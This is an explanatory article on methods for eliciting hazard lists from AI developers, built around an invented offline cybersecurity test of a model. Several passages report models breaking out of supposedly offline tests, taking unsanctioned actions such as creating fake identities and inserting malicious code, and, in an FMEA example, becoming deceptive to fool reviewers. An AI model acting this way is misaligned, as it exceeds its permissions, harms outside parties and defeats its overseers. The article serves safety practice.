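# Eliciting Hazards from AI Developers: Structured Methods and Open-Ended Questions

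## What a hazard list is and how lists are compared

Hazard identification is the part of safety work in which people write down what could go wrong with a system, ideally before anyone builds, tests or sells it. The result is a hazard list, which engineers often keep in a database called a hazard log. Chemical companies and aircraft makers have drawn up such lists for decades, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now have to do the same. One way to get a list from developers is to ask an open question, such as "What could go wrong?", and write down the answers. Another is to lead them through a procedure that sets the questions they answer about each part of the system.

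The choice matters because the rest of the safety work starts from the list. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews methods that AI companies could borrow from other industries. It follows the international standard in splitting risk assessment into three steps: identify the risks, analyse their causes and likelihood, and evaluate whether they are acceptable. A hazard that nobody lists in the first step is left out of the other two, so nobody estimates its likelihood, designs a test for it or builds a safeguard against it.

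Readers also can't tell from a hazard list alone whether it is complete. NOPSEMA's *Hazard identification* (2022), guidance from Australia's offshore oil and gas safety regulator, warns operators not to take a hazard's absence from an earlier study as a sign of safety. The study may have been poor, its team may have ruled the hazard out on a wrong assumption, or the facility may have changed since. AI developers have faced this problem too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in September 2026 that its pre-release testing had not led it to expect four incidents in which models under test broke into real outside systems.

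A hazard belongs on the list even when a safeguard against it already exists. When people leave out such a hazard as too unlikely, they are often assuming that the safeguard works, as NOPSEMA points out. But safeguards deteriorate, and staff may neglect one if they don't know how much depends on it.

### The offline-test example

Take an invented case, the offline-test example. A developer is about to run an automated cybersecurity test of a new model. The model gets access to a fictional company's network and a task: break into one of the machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. All of this should happen in an environment with no internet connection. The design has four elements:

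- the task instructions, which set out what the model should find and what it may do
- the network connection, which joins the model's machine to the fictional targets and should join it to nothing else
- the tools and credentials, meaning the programs the model can run and the passwords and keys it can use
- the stop procedure, by which a person or a monitoring program ends a run

The work involves three roles. The test designer writes the instructions and picks the targets. The infrastructure team builds the machines and the network. The run operator starts and watches each run and can stop it.

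The example borrows from real incidents, including those in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where the instructions said there was no internet access but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anyone who applies a method to the example therefore already knows one of the right answers. The example can illustrate how a method works, but success on it isn't evidence that the method is effective.

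### Losses, hazards, failure modes and causes

A loss is an outcome that the people concerned consider unacceptable. In the offline test, one loss would be damage to the computers of a company unconnected to the test. A hazard is a state or condition of the system that can lead to a loss, such as the model under test being able to send commands to computers outside the test environment.

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the manual for one of the structured methods, separates hazards from losses by what the designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind that carries it to a town. The infrastructure team can close the network connection, but it can't control the passwords on a stranger's server. The handbook therefore defines a hazard as a condition that will lead to a loss in the worst surroundings,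 even if it would not in others. An open connection is a hazard throughout a test that runs for months, even if no model uses it.

A failure mode is a particular way a part or step can go wrong. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives as examples a valve that does not open and a software timeout that comes too early. In the offline test, a stop command that does not end the run would be a failure mode. The term "causal factor" is broader and covers any technical, human or organisational condition that helps cause a hazard. An example would be the test designer and the infrastructure team each assuming that the other has checked the connection.

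Hazards can arise without any failure. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped the car ferries in Washington state. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and staff had to wait for tow trucks. Every device had worked as its makers intended. Similarly, in the offline test, a stranger's server could come under attack even if the network passes traffic exactly as configured and the model pursues its task as instructed.

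Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, use "hazard" differently, to mean the source of a risk, and they count a model's capabilities among such sources. By their definition, "the model can write working attack code" could go on the list. Leveson and Thomas's definition excludes it, at least for this test, because a hazard has to be a condition that the designers want to prevent, and the purpose of the test is to measure that ability.

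Even people who agree on the definition can write the same concern down in very different ways. Suppose one team studies the offline test and writes a single line: the model can send commands to computers outside the test environment. A second team writes five:

1. A firewall rule allows outgoing connections.
2. The test designer and the infrastructure team each believe that the other has checked the connection.
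3. A server that the environment uses to install software also forwards other traffic.
4. Somebody opens a connection for maintenance and forgets to close it.
5. The checklist for starting a run has no step for testing the connection.

The second team listed five items and the first team only one, but all five are causes of the hazard that the first team named. The longer list is more useful to the engineer who has to fix the network. The shorter list has the advantage of also covering a sixth cause that neither team has thought of.

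Training can also raise or lower the count. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing hazards with their causes is a common mistake, and they advise analysts to start merging entries once a list grows beyond about seven to ten. They also divide a single hazard, "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", into ten sub-hazards of braking, acceleration and steering. The regulator NOPSEMA warns instead that an entry such as "corrosion" may be too generic, and that the team may have to record where the corrosion can occur, under what circumstances and at what rate. A team that learned from Leveson and Thomas's handbook would probably produce a shorter list than a team that learned from NOPSEMA, even if both knew the system equally well.

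### From an open question to STPA

Ways of asking differ in how much the person asking settles before the developers start to answer. From least structure to most:

- With an open question, developers list what could go wrong and get no categories, prompts or procedure.
- With category prompts, they get a set of headings, such as misuse, equipment faults and human error, and look for hazards under each.
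- In a brainstorm, a group produces ideas together; in a red-team brainstorm, its members have the assignment of finding faults in the system or ways to misuse it.
- In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its project has failed and writes down why.
- In HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a design part by part and applies fixed guide words, such as "no", "more" or "other than", each of which suggests a departure from what the design intends.
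- In STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), analysts name the losses and hazards, draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, work out how each command could become unsafe, and then look for the reasons why that might happen.

The order in the middle is loose. A strict facilitator can give a brainstorm more structure than a short set of headings would.

FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis) belongs near HAZOP on this scale. Electropedia's *failure modes and effects analysis* (2015) defines it as a qualitative study of possible failure modes and faults in a system's parts and of their effects at different levels. Touzet and colleagues sketch a possible entry for AI, in which the part is a model's alignment mechanism, such as training on human feedback, and the failure mode is that the model becomes deceptive. The cause is that training rewards outputs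 that trick the human reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions to pursue its own goals. An FMEA team starts from parts that fail, whereas a HAZOP team starts from departures from the design's intention, whether or not anything has broken.

More structured methods take more time, and the extra time isn't always worth it. NOPSEMA expects a simple brainstorm with guide words to find most hazards at many facilities. It suggests more detailed techniques where a hazard is complex, where the causes of an incident are uncertain, or where the operator is new to that type of facility. The last condition seems to fit most tests of a new AI model. Koessler and Schuett advise AI companies to use several techniques in any given situation.

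The methods also produce different kinds of entry, which makes their totals hard to compare. An FMEA team lists failure modes, and a HAZOP team lists deviations. STPA analysts list hazards in the first step, and most of their later entries are unsafe commands and explanations for them. A report that one method found twice as many items as another means little until someone traces both sets of items back to hazards.

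### Comparing two lists

Yield is the number of distinct hazards that a method or group produces. Overlap is the number of hazards that two lists share. Both depend on someone's judgement about which entries mean the same thing. *Measuring Hazard Identification*, by Caseley, Guerra and Froome, describes a real case of this judgement. The UK Ministry of Defence was assessing two contractors competing to supply the same equipment for a land vehicle, so it had two hazard logs for one set of requirements. Independent safety auditors matched the entries.

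Some pairs of entries differed only in wording. Others took more thought to match. For example, one contractor listed "exposure to excessive noise" and the other "high audible noise level", which could also cover noise that gives away a position to the enemy. The hardest cases were those in which several entries on one list corresponded to a single entry on the other. The first contractor listed a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications, while the second listed only "human error". It isn't obvious whether to count this as one overlap or three. Some hazards appeared on only one list, such as excessive vibration on one contractor's and inadequate ventilation on the other's.

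Midway through the assessment phase, the logs contained 45 and 33 hazards (excluding some optional enhancements that the ministry later abandoned), and the auditor matched 22. Counting each match once gives 45 + 33 − 22 = 56 distinct hazards, of which 39% appeared in both logs. At the end of the phase, the logs contained 40 and 41 hazards with 35 matches, so 76% of the 46 distinct hazards appeared in both. Caseley and colleagues think the process may have matured in between. That is plausible, but part of the rise could also come from more lenient matching, since a different auditor did the second matching without seeing the first auditor's results.

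Three ratios allow a finer comparison. They come from Suokas's 1985 Finnish dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, which evaluated HAZOP and work safety analysis, a method for workplace hazards. *Evaluation of the quality of safety and risk analysis* (1988) later proposed them as general measures, arguing that critics who called safety analyses incomplete had very little scientific evaluation to support that criticism.

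These invented figures for the offline test illustrate the ratios. Team A uses FMEA and lists 6 hazards. Team B lists 9, of which 4 match Team A's, so there are 11 distinct hazards. Of those 11, 8 involve a failing part and so fall within the scope of FMEA, including all 6 of Team A's. Accident reports from similar tests describe 5 hazards, and Team A found 2 of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Team A |
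|---|---|---|
| Yield | distinct hazards on the list | 6 |
| Overlap | hazards on both lists | 4 |
| Reliability | hazards that one team found ÷ all hazards found in the experiment | 6 ÷ 11 = 55% |
| Coverage | hazards that a method found ÷ all hazards found that fall within the method's scope | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| Validity | hazards in accident reports that the method also found ÷ all hazards in accident reports | 2 ÷ 5 = 40% |

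Team A's score can look respectable or poor depending on the denominator. Reliability compares a team only with the other teams in the experiment, so it doesn't account for hazards that every team missed. Two teams that miss the same hazards can submit identical lists and each score 100%. Capture-recapture, a technique biologists use to count animals, can estimate how many hazards both teams missed. Coverage leaves out hazards the method wasn't designed to find. That is fair to FMEA, but it doesn't help a developer who used only FMEA.

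Validity is the only one of the three with a standard from outside the experiment, and that standard is hard to obtain. Caseley and colleagues note that even after a system has gone out of service, its accidents may not have revealed all of its hazards. Researchers also don't always apply the method they are judging. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a data bank. Already knowing what had gone wrong, they then decided which contributing causes each method would have revealed if used across the whole plant. A new kind of AI test may have no accident reports at all, and once some exist, the developers will probably have read them before writing their lists.

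All five measures also give a trivial hazard the same weight as a catastrophic one. Suokas addressed this by assessing the practical significance of differences between analyses, based on how many remedial measures each method implied and how many accidents and days of absence from work were at stake. The dissertation also counted hazards, deviations (events that can lead to an accident) and determining factors (constant pitfalls in the workplace) separately, so that causes were not counted as hazards.

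## Asking developers an open question, then prompting with categories

The simplest way to get a hazard list is to ask a developer what could go wrong and write down the answer. Decision analysis, a field in which consultants help people work out what they want before they choose, offers a good model for such an interview. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes Keeney's interviews with 12 executives of Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate was forming from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney met each executive alone for about an hour and began by asking for any objectives, hopes, aspirations, desires or plans they had for the new organisation. While they talked, Keeney wrote down every statement that pointed to an objective. After that, Keeney asked about subjects they had barely touched, such as the company's objectives for its customers.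 Each executive later received a written list and could change it or add to it.

A hazard interview can follow the same order. For the offline test, the interviewer might open with "What could go wrong in this test, for us or for anyone else?" Without "or for anyone else", a developer may think the question is about the schedule. It also helps to remind the developer that a hazard counts even if a safeguard already deals with it.

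Follow-up questions should not suggest topics. An interviewer can keep the developer talking by asking "What else?", "How would that happen?" or "Who would it affect?" A question like "Have you thought about the network?" is already a prompt, and an interviewer who asks it too early can't tell which hazards the developer would have named without help.

Interviewing people one at a time takes longer than holding a meeting, but *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) advises delaying group discussion until each person has made a list, because people drift from their own ideas to the ones they hear. A written question also lets people answer separately and takes less time than interviews, but no interviewer is there to ask what a vague entry means.

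As a rule of thumb, it is reasonable to end the free answer after two neutral follow-ups in a row produce nothing. The experiments below suggest that a developer who says "that's everything" is usually wrong.

### What an open question is good for

An open question needs no diagrams, categories or trained facilitator, so a small team can ask it the day before a test. Developers can also name hazards that no existing category covers, and their answers show which hazards come to mind without prompting. If nobody on the infrastructure team mentions harm to outsiders, the interviewer learns something about the team that they would have missed by first showing it a list that included "harm to outsiders".

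*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of which risks are salient to AI developers. The researchers collected about 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. About 64,000 of the cards had a section related to risk, but about 85% of those sections had no substantive risk information, usually because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the remaining sections and compared them with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm.

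Developers wrote mostly about technical matters such as model limitations, safety problems and bias. Those categories account for over half of the recorded harms, so this focus was mostly reasonable. But developers rarely wrote about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on human behaviour, which developers find especially hard to foresee.

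Model cards are a poor substitute for interviews because a developer may know of a risk but not want to publish it. Optimism and reluctance to raise concerns can also shorten the list a developer gives in private. Still, the pattern gives an interviewer a reason to have "misuse" ready as a category to prompt with after the open question.

### Why unaided lists are short

Even people who have every reason to give a complete answer leave out about half of what they know. The best evidence concerns people's own objectives, on which they are the authority. In each of three experiments, Bond and colleagues asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in a real decision. The students then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that were relevant to them, and marked which of those matched something they had already written. The ticked objectives they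 left unmarked were ones they recognised as their own but had failed to list.

In the first experiment, 62 students thought about choosing a business school, a decision they had all recently made. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives, of which they had thought of 6.0 themselves and recognised the other 7.6 only from the list. Of the students, 71% had failed to think of at least one of their own top five. The second experiment, with 70 executive students, had similar averages, with 6.6 objectives thought of unaided and 7.7 recognised. These participants ranked their ten most important objectives a week later, when they would have been less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. By that ranking, 35% had failed to think of their most important objective.

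More time didn't help much. In the third experiment, 28 students choosing a summer internship had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still produced only 6.8 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked.

Importance ratings from the internship experiment suggest that students weren't just ticking objectives they didn't care about. On a nine-point scale, they gave the objectives they had missed an average of 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had produced. They gave 4.7 to a benchmark objective that only five students had ticked, and 2.9 to one that nobody had mentioned. Bond and colleagues also noticed that participants were generous in claiming matches, which made their original lists look more complete than they were. One participant counted "provides an enjoyable environment" as the same objective as making good networking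 contacts.

The Seagate executives did no better, although Keeney had prompted them with categories and given them a chance to revise. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and when they saw the combined list, they agreed it represented what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. This is a strong argument for interviewing more than one person about hazards.

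These results probably understate the problem for hazards, because a developer may never have known about a hazard, whereas a student will recognise a forgotten objective on seeing it. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, a 2020 workshop paper, makes the related point that it is hard to foresee failures one has never observed, or that arise in new contexts, even when they look predictable in hindsight.

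After students saw how many of their own objectives for buying a poster they had missed, Bond and colleagues asked them why. Of the 78 who gave a usable answer, about half said their thinking had been too narrow, and 36% said they hadn't thought hard enough. The data from the earlier experiments fit both explanations. The researchers sorted each master list into four categories and calculated how many objectives a person would have produced from each if categories made no difference. In one experiment, participants produced 2.60 objectives from their best category, compared with an expected 1.84, and 0.58 from their worst, compared with an expected 1.36. People seem to think mostly about one familiar category and very little about the others, and to stop too soon even in the familiar one.

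### The car that would not start

People are also bad at noticing that a list is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the three published in 1978. Participants saw a fault tree, which is a diagram of the possible causes of an unwanted event, in this case a car failing to start. The full tree had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two other groups saw trees with three of the six main branches removed.

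The students moved very few of the missing causes into "all other problems", which suggests they didn't notice the gaps. The 93 students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of failures in that category. For the 29 students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches, the figure should have been 46.8%, based on the first group's estimates, but they put it at 14.0%. Another 26 students saw a tree without the battery, fuel and engine branches and put it at 22.7%, when it should have been 61.1%.

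The experimenters repeated the test with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. Their figure for "other" rose from 6.0% to 21.5%, when it should have reached 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, though the mechanics made about 40% of the necessary adjustment, compared with about 16% for the students who saw the same pruned tree. The two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people, so the difference from the students may not mean much.

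The participants in this experiment were judging somebody else's list, so it is better evidence about what happens when an interviewer hands out categories than about why people write short lists of their own. A developer who gets a list of categories with an important one missing probably won't notice, and may come away more confident than before. In a follow-up study, people who saw a pruned tree judged starting failures less likely overall.

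There is some dispute about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to separate three explanations: availability (causes that people can't see don't come to mind), ambiguity, and the credibility of the tree. If credibility plays a part, an interviewer could help by saying that the headings are incomplete. But the original participants got a mild version of that warning in their instructions, that the branches probably didn't cover all possibilities, and it didn't prevent the effect.

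### The second request

After the developer answers freely, the interviewer asks again, adding a challenge, categories or both. Bond and colleagues compared several ways of asking again with 295 business students, who had first listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship. One group was then asked only to review the list and add anything missing. All the other groups first read that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives on the first attempt, and that the ones they miss are just as important.

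| Second request | Average number added | Share who added at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any under four category headings | 3.56 | 81% |

The warning accounted for most of the added entries. Headings produced slightly more than the warning alone, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Asking for a specific number helped, and the researchers suggest asking people to roughly double their list. Students rated the additions about as highly as their original entries, at 7.2 and 7.3 out of 9.

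That last result may not carry over to hazards. A student can say with authority whether an objective matters, but a developer asked for nine more hazards may invent nine far-fetched ones without realizing they are far-fetched. Someone else has to check the added hazards before they count as an improvement.

To measure how much the categories add, the interviewer should also record the stage at which each entry appeared, then merge entries that describe the same hazard. Otherwise duplicates can inflate the gain, as an earlier experiment in the same paper shows. Twenty doctoral students listed objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then tried again under five headings, such as "personal objectives after graduating". They added an average of 4.5 entries, but when they matched everything against a master list, the additions covered only 2.9 objectives that were missing from their first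 lists. This was still an increase of about 30%, though the students recognised more than nine other relevant objectives only when they saw the master list.

### Do prompts narrow people's thinking?

Memory researchers have found that showing people some items from a list can make it harder for them to recall the rest, an effect known as part-list cueing. If the same happens when developers try to recall hazards, an interviewer who starts with an example could get a worse list than one who gives none.

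Bond and colleagues found signs of this when they varied the instructions for a first attempt. They gave 158 business students either a blank page, a page divided into categories, or a page with four sample objectives. When the students later saw a master list, those given samples recognised an average of 10.8 objectives they had missed, compared with 7.9 for those given a blank page. The samples may have been unusually narrow, however, since three concerned reputation or ranking and the fourth was the quality of the marketing course. A more varied set might have led students to miss fewer objectives.

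Giving students category headings at the outset did no such harm, but it made their lists more detailed without making them more complete. Students with headings wrote 12.7 entries, compared with 9.2 for those who started with a blank page, but both groups missed 7.9 objectives. A team that only counted entries would have overestimated the benefit of the headings.

The usual reply to the objection is to ask the open question first. Once a developer has written a free answer, examples can't remove anything from it, and any hazards the prompts elicit are additions. This seems right, and Bond and colleagues recommend this order, but their experiments never compared showing examples before a free answer with showing the same examples after it. Examples could also still narrow the second round by drawing a developer towards variations on an incident they have just read about.

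It therefore makes sense to move from general to specific, starting with the free answer, then the warning with a target number, then headings, and finally detailed examples or a full catalogue. The catalogue is worth showing even that late, since the students still recognised relevant objectives on the master list after using all the other help.

### Experiments with people who build AI

*Farsight* (Wang et al., 2024) reports the most informative experiment with AI developers so far. It tested a tool, also called Farsight, on 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts. The tool is for people who build applications by writing prompts for a language model. It retrieves news reports of AI incidents that resemble the user's prompt, and it generates possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit.

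Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without an aid. Participants then had up to 25 minutes to study a classifier for toxic text with one of three aids: Farsight, a lighter version called Farsight Lite, or a document that combined Microsoft's questions about who might suffer harm with a taxonomy of 20 harm categories. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, participants listed harms from an article summariser, again without an aid.

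People who had used Farsight listed 2.4 more harms in the last task than in the first, and users of Farsight Lite listed 3.0 more. Those who had worked with the questions and the taxonomy listed 0.1 fewer. It looks as if people learned something they could apply to a new system from concrete incidents and generated examples, but not from twenty abstract categories.

This is a different question from whether headings add hazards to a list that a developer has just finished, because every task involved a new application. A direct count of harms listed with the tool open would also be hard to interpret, since language models had written many of the entries and participants had merely selected them. (Lists that language models write without any developer raise separate problems.)

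To assess quality, seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of the harms without knowing which aid had produced them, and the average scores stayed about the same. But agreement between the raters was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the seven were also authors of the paper. The experiment therefore gives good evidence about how many harms participants listed, but weak evidence about the quality of those harms. Its statistical analysis also did not measure variety, so a participant who listed five kinds of biased summary could score higher than one who listed four unrelated harms.

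AHA!, a tool that Buçinca and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with short scenarios and has language models or paid crowd workers write examples of how a planned AI system could harm particular groups of people. ExploreGen generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. *RiskLens* (2026) reviews both as ways to make consequences concrete enough for designers to examine. That leaves open whether developers who use the tools produce longer, more varied or better lists of hazards.

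Recent work has moved towards using past incidents as prompts. RiskRAG (Rao et al., 2025) suggests risks for a new model based on other developers' model cards and the AI Incident Database. *RiskLens* ranks past incidents by how closely they match a product's technical, operational and user-facing features. Such matching might reduce fixation if it finds incidents from unfamiliar areas, or increase it if the closest matches resemble each other. Counting harms alone wouldn't distinguish between these effects.

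Incidents are worth using because they recur. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023) cites a Microsoft chatbot that learned to repeat hate speech in 2016 and a South Korean one that used offensive language towards minorities in 2020. The paper describes a classroom trial of such cases, meant to raise students' awareness of AI harms. That awareness is useful, but it is not a list of hazards for a particular system.

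### Choosing the headings

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk taxonomies to AI companies, partly because taxonomies can be used in many other techniques. They are more reserved about checklists, which they class as a tool for evaluating risks in routine decisions rather than finding new ones. A checklist of open questions works much like a set of headings, but a closed question such as "Have you considered misuse?" lets developers answer yes without naming any hazards.

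Published taxonomies also have gaps. One widely used set from Google DeepMind, which Rao and colleagues also used, has six groups: toxic or unfair representation, misinformation, harms to information and safety, malicious use, threats to people's autonomy and integrity, and damage to the economy, society or the environment. When researchers at MIT used a version of it to organise 967 risks from 43 frameworks, they had to add a seventh group for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems themselves. A team that prepared the offline test with the original six would have had no obvious place for a model that attacks a stranger's server while carrying out its task as instructed. For a test like this, the parts of the system are probably better headings than types of social harm.

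### The offline test

Suppose an interviewer asks an engineer on the infrastructure team what could go wrong in the offline test. All the answers here are invented. The engineer's free answer has three entries:

1. The results of a run exist only on the model's machine, which may crash.
2. The model can damage a fictional target so badly that later runs can't use it.
3. The hidden text is readable without breaking into anything.

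The interviewer explains that most people miss about half at the first attempt and asks for three more. The engineer comes up with two:

4. A run can go on for days and use up the computing budget.
5. Two runs share a machine, so the model in one can read the notes of the other.

Then the interviewer shows five headings: task instructions, network connection, tools and credentials, stop procedure, and people outside the test. The engineer adds five entries:

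6. The model can send commands to computers outside the test environment.
7. A firewall rule still lets traffic through for software updates.
8. A key on the model's machine also opens the company's real systems.
9. Programs that the model has started can keep running after the stop command.
10. The model could reach a stranger's server.

The headings added three distinct hazards, although they produced five new entries. Entry 7 is a cause of entry 6, and entry 10 is the same hazard seen from the stranger's side. With three hazards from the free answer and two from the warning, the total is eight.

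The first five hazards threaten the results or the budget, and the last three can harm somebody else or the company's own systems. An interviewer who had started with the headings would have ended up with a similar list but not learned that this engineer thinks of the test mainly as an experiment to protect. The heading "network connection" also nearly gives away entry 6.

The test designer and the infrastructure team may each believe that the other has checked the connection. This cause is still missing because none of the five headings covers handovers between people. An engineer who has written something under most of the headings has little reason to suspect that a sixth is needed.

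## How developers' optimism and silence shorten the list

Prompts help with hazards that a developer hasn't thought of. They help less with hazards the developer leaves out on purpose, either because they seem too unlikely to mention or because they seem serious and mentioning them would cause trouble.

Suppose the finished list for the offline test doesn't mention that a run can continue after the stop command. There are three possible explanations:

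- **The run operator never thought of it.** Related hazards are then probably missing too, such as a monitoring program that fails to notice when a run should end. Category prompts can help, as can accounts of past incidents and people with other jobs.
- **The operator thought of it but judged it too unlikely.** It may have left a trace in a draft or a chat message. The remedy is to write down every hazard before anyone judges its likelihood, and then to judge it against records of similar tests.
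- **The operator thinks it is serious and keeps quiet.** The list may contain a milder version, such as "the stop procedure could be faster", or the hazard may appear only once it has caused a problem. More prompts won't help here. The operator needs a safe way to report the hazard, and someone has to be willing to act on the report.

The finished list alone rarely shows which of these happened. An interviewer can find out more by asking "Which hazards did you consider and leave out, and why?"

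Kutsch and Hall (2010), in *Deliberate ignorance in project risk management*, interviewed 18 managers of IT projects and found four reasons why people leave out risks they know about. Some managers treated a risk as off-topic, usually because it concerned people and was harder to describe than a technical fault. Sometimes the parties couldn't agree on whether a risk was real. In other projects, people accepted a risk was real but wouldn't spend money on something that hadn't happened yet. The fourth reason was taboo. One manager kept quiet about risks while bidding for a contract to seem competent, and another feared that the client would choose a competitor.

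Kutsch and Hall coded five of the 18 projects as affected by taboo, and two of those five had no risk management. They deliberately chose projects in unusual difficulty, so these figures don't measure how common the problem is.

### Optimism bias and the outside view

Optimism bias is the tendency to overlook or play down bad outcomes, especially of one's own project. The closely related planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the cost, duration and risks of a plan and overrate its benefits. *Neglecting the risks of a project* (2023) repeats the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of the new Scottish Parliament building, which had a budget of £40 million in 1997 and eventually cost £431 million.

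Kahneman and Amos Tversky attributed the planning fallacy to how planners make predictions in 1977, and Kahneman and Dan Lovallo applied this explanation to business executives in 2003. Planners usually take an inside view, predicting from the details of their own project, such as its steps, its resources and the obstacles they can foresee. With an outside view, they would look at how similar projects turned out.

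An engineer taking an inside view of the offline test might reason that the model has no way out because the firewall blocks outgoing traffic and a colleague has checked it. With an outside view, the engineer would ask how often models have reached the internet from tests their developers believed were offline. That frequency accounts for causes nobody on the team has imagined, because some of them have already occurred in other people's tests.

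The procedure for taking an outside view is called reference class forecasting. Emmons, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification*, set out Kahneman and Tversky's five steps:

1. Choose a class of comparable past projects.
2. Find out how their outcomes were distributed.
3. Make an intuitive estimate for the new project.
4. Assess how predictable such outcomes are.
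5. Correct the intuitive estimate in the light of the other steps.

This improves the likelihood estimate, but it lengthens the list only if the records also describe what happened, as some AI records do. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) mentions 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models that the UK's AI Security Institute documented during cybersecurity testing. They included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Either could be added directly to the list for the offline test. To calculate a rate from the 19 actions, a developer would also need the number of runs.

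### Risk lists from 28 space projects

The best-known attempt to find these biases in real risk lists is Emmons's 2017 dissertation on robotic space projects, *Risk Identification and Evaluation Biases and a Management Framework for their Mitigation*. Emmons collected hundreds of risks from the risk matrices of 28 projects, which are grids where teams place each risk by its likelihood and consequences. He sorted the risks into categories and compared them with later cost changes in the same categories. Risks from outside the project, such as budget decisions by Congress and changes in agency policy, appeared too rarely and were rated too low, given what they eventually cost.

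Emmons attributes the pattern to four biases: optimism, the planning fallacy, anchoring (relying too much on initial information) and the ambiguity effect (letting missing information distort a decision). The dissertation reports statistically significant support for all four. But Emmons measured a mismatch between lists and costs, and inferred the biases from it. Managers might concentrate on internal risks because they can do something about them. They might also keep quiet about the budget.

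Good risk management could produce some of the mismatch. If a team lists a technical risk and fixes it, the risk adds little cost, and external risks then look neglected by comparison. Reeves, Eveleigh and colleagues, in *The Impact of Early Design Phase Risk Identification Biases*, acknowledge that internal risks may be easier to reduce once identified. Their own NASA study had data from only two missions when they described it. In one of their examples, budget cuts delayed a project's launch, and the launch provider's full schedule then delayed it further. They consider the cuts foreseeable and the further delay arguably unforeseeable.

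In a 2018 paper, Emmons and colleagues turn the findings into an 11-question checklist for project leaders. The questions include whether comparable projects exist, whether anyone from outside the team has helped to identify risks, and whether the risk list includes risks beyond the manager's control. To validate the checklist, they surveyed 17 aerospace practitioners, most of them with at least 25 years in the industry. Ten of the 17 (59%, with a 90% confidence interval from 39% to 79%) rated it moderately or very effective. The survey shows that experienced people find the checklist fairly sensible, but it didn't test whether teams that use it produce better risk lists, which Emmons and colleagues leave to future research.

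In their free comments, several respondents said that fear of cancellation or unwanted attention affects which risks a project reports. One wrote that teams typically work on a problem for too long before calling it a risk, and by then it is too late to handle it well. If the same thing happened in the 28 projects, some of the apparent optimism in their matrices was developers keeping quiet about risks. The checklist would do little to prevent this, because an engineer who fears cancellation can answer all 11 questions without mentioning the hazard.

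### When listing more risks makes people more confident

*Identification of More Risks Can Lead to Increased Over-Optimism* (Jørgensen, 2010) gives some reason to doubt that a long hazard list is a sign of a cautious team. Its starting point was a 2004 study by Sanna and Schwarz, in which students who had to list 12 ways to fail an exam predicted better results than students who had to list three.

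Jørgensen ran four similar experiments with software professionals. In each, one randomly assigned group spent little effort on identifying risks and the other spent more. In three of them, developers then estimated how many hours they would need to build a small system and how likely the project was to succeed. Success meant roughly that the estimate would hold and, in two of the three, that the client would also be satisfied. In the fourth, Jørgensen asked project managers about the success of next year's conference, over which they had no influence.

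| Participants | Average number of risks (less effort / more effort) | Median estimate in hours | Median chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 developers, Ukraine | 2.5 / 3.0 | 160 / 150 | 80% / 80% |
| 49 developers, Vietnam | 1.0 / 3.4 | 120 / 80 | 80% / 85% |
| 50 developers, Poland | 1.0 / 4.1 | 316 / 200 | 70% / 80% |
| 29 project managers, Norway | 2.9 / 7.9 | not asked | 55% / 70% |

The group that worked harder on risks did not become more cautious in any experiment. The individual differences are statistically weak, with one-sided p-values between 0.05 and 0.3, and Jørgensen relies on their all being in the same direction. Pooling the p-values with Stouffer's method gives about 0.06 for the estimated hours and 0.02 for the estimated chance of success. The effect on confidence is therefore probably real, but the effect on the hour estimates is less certain.

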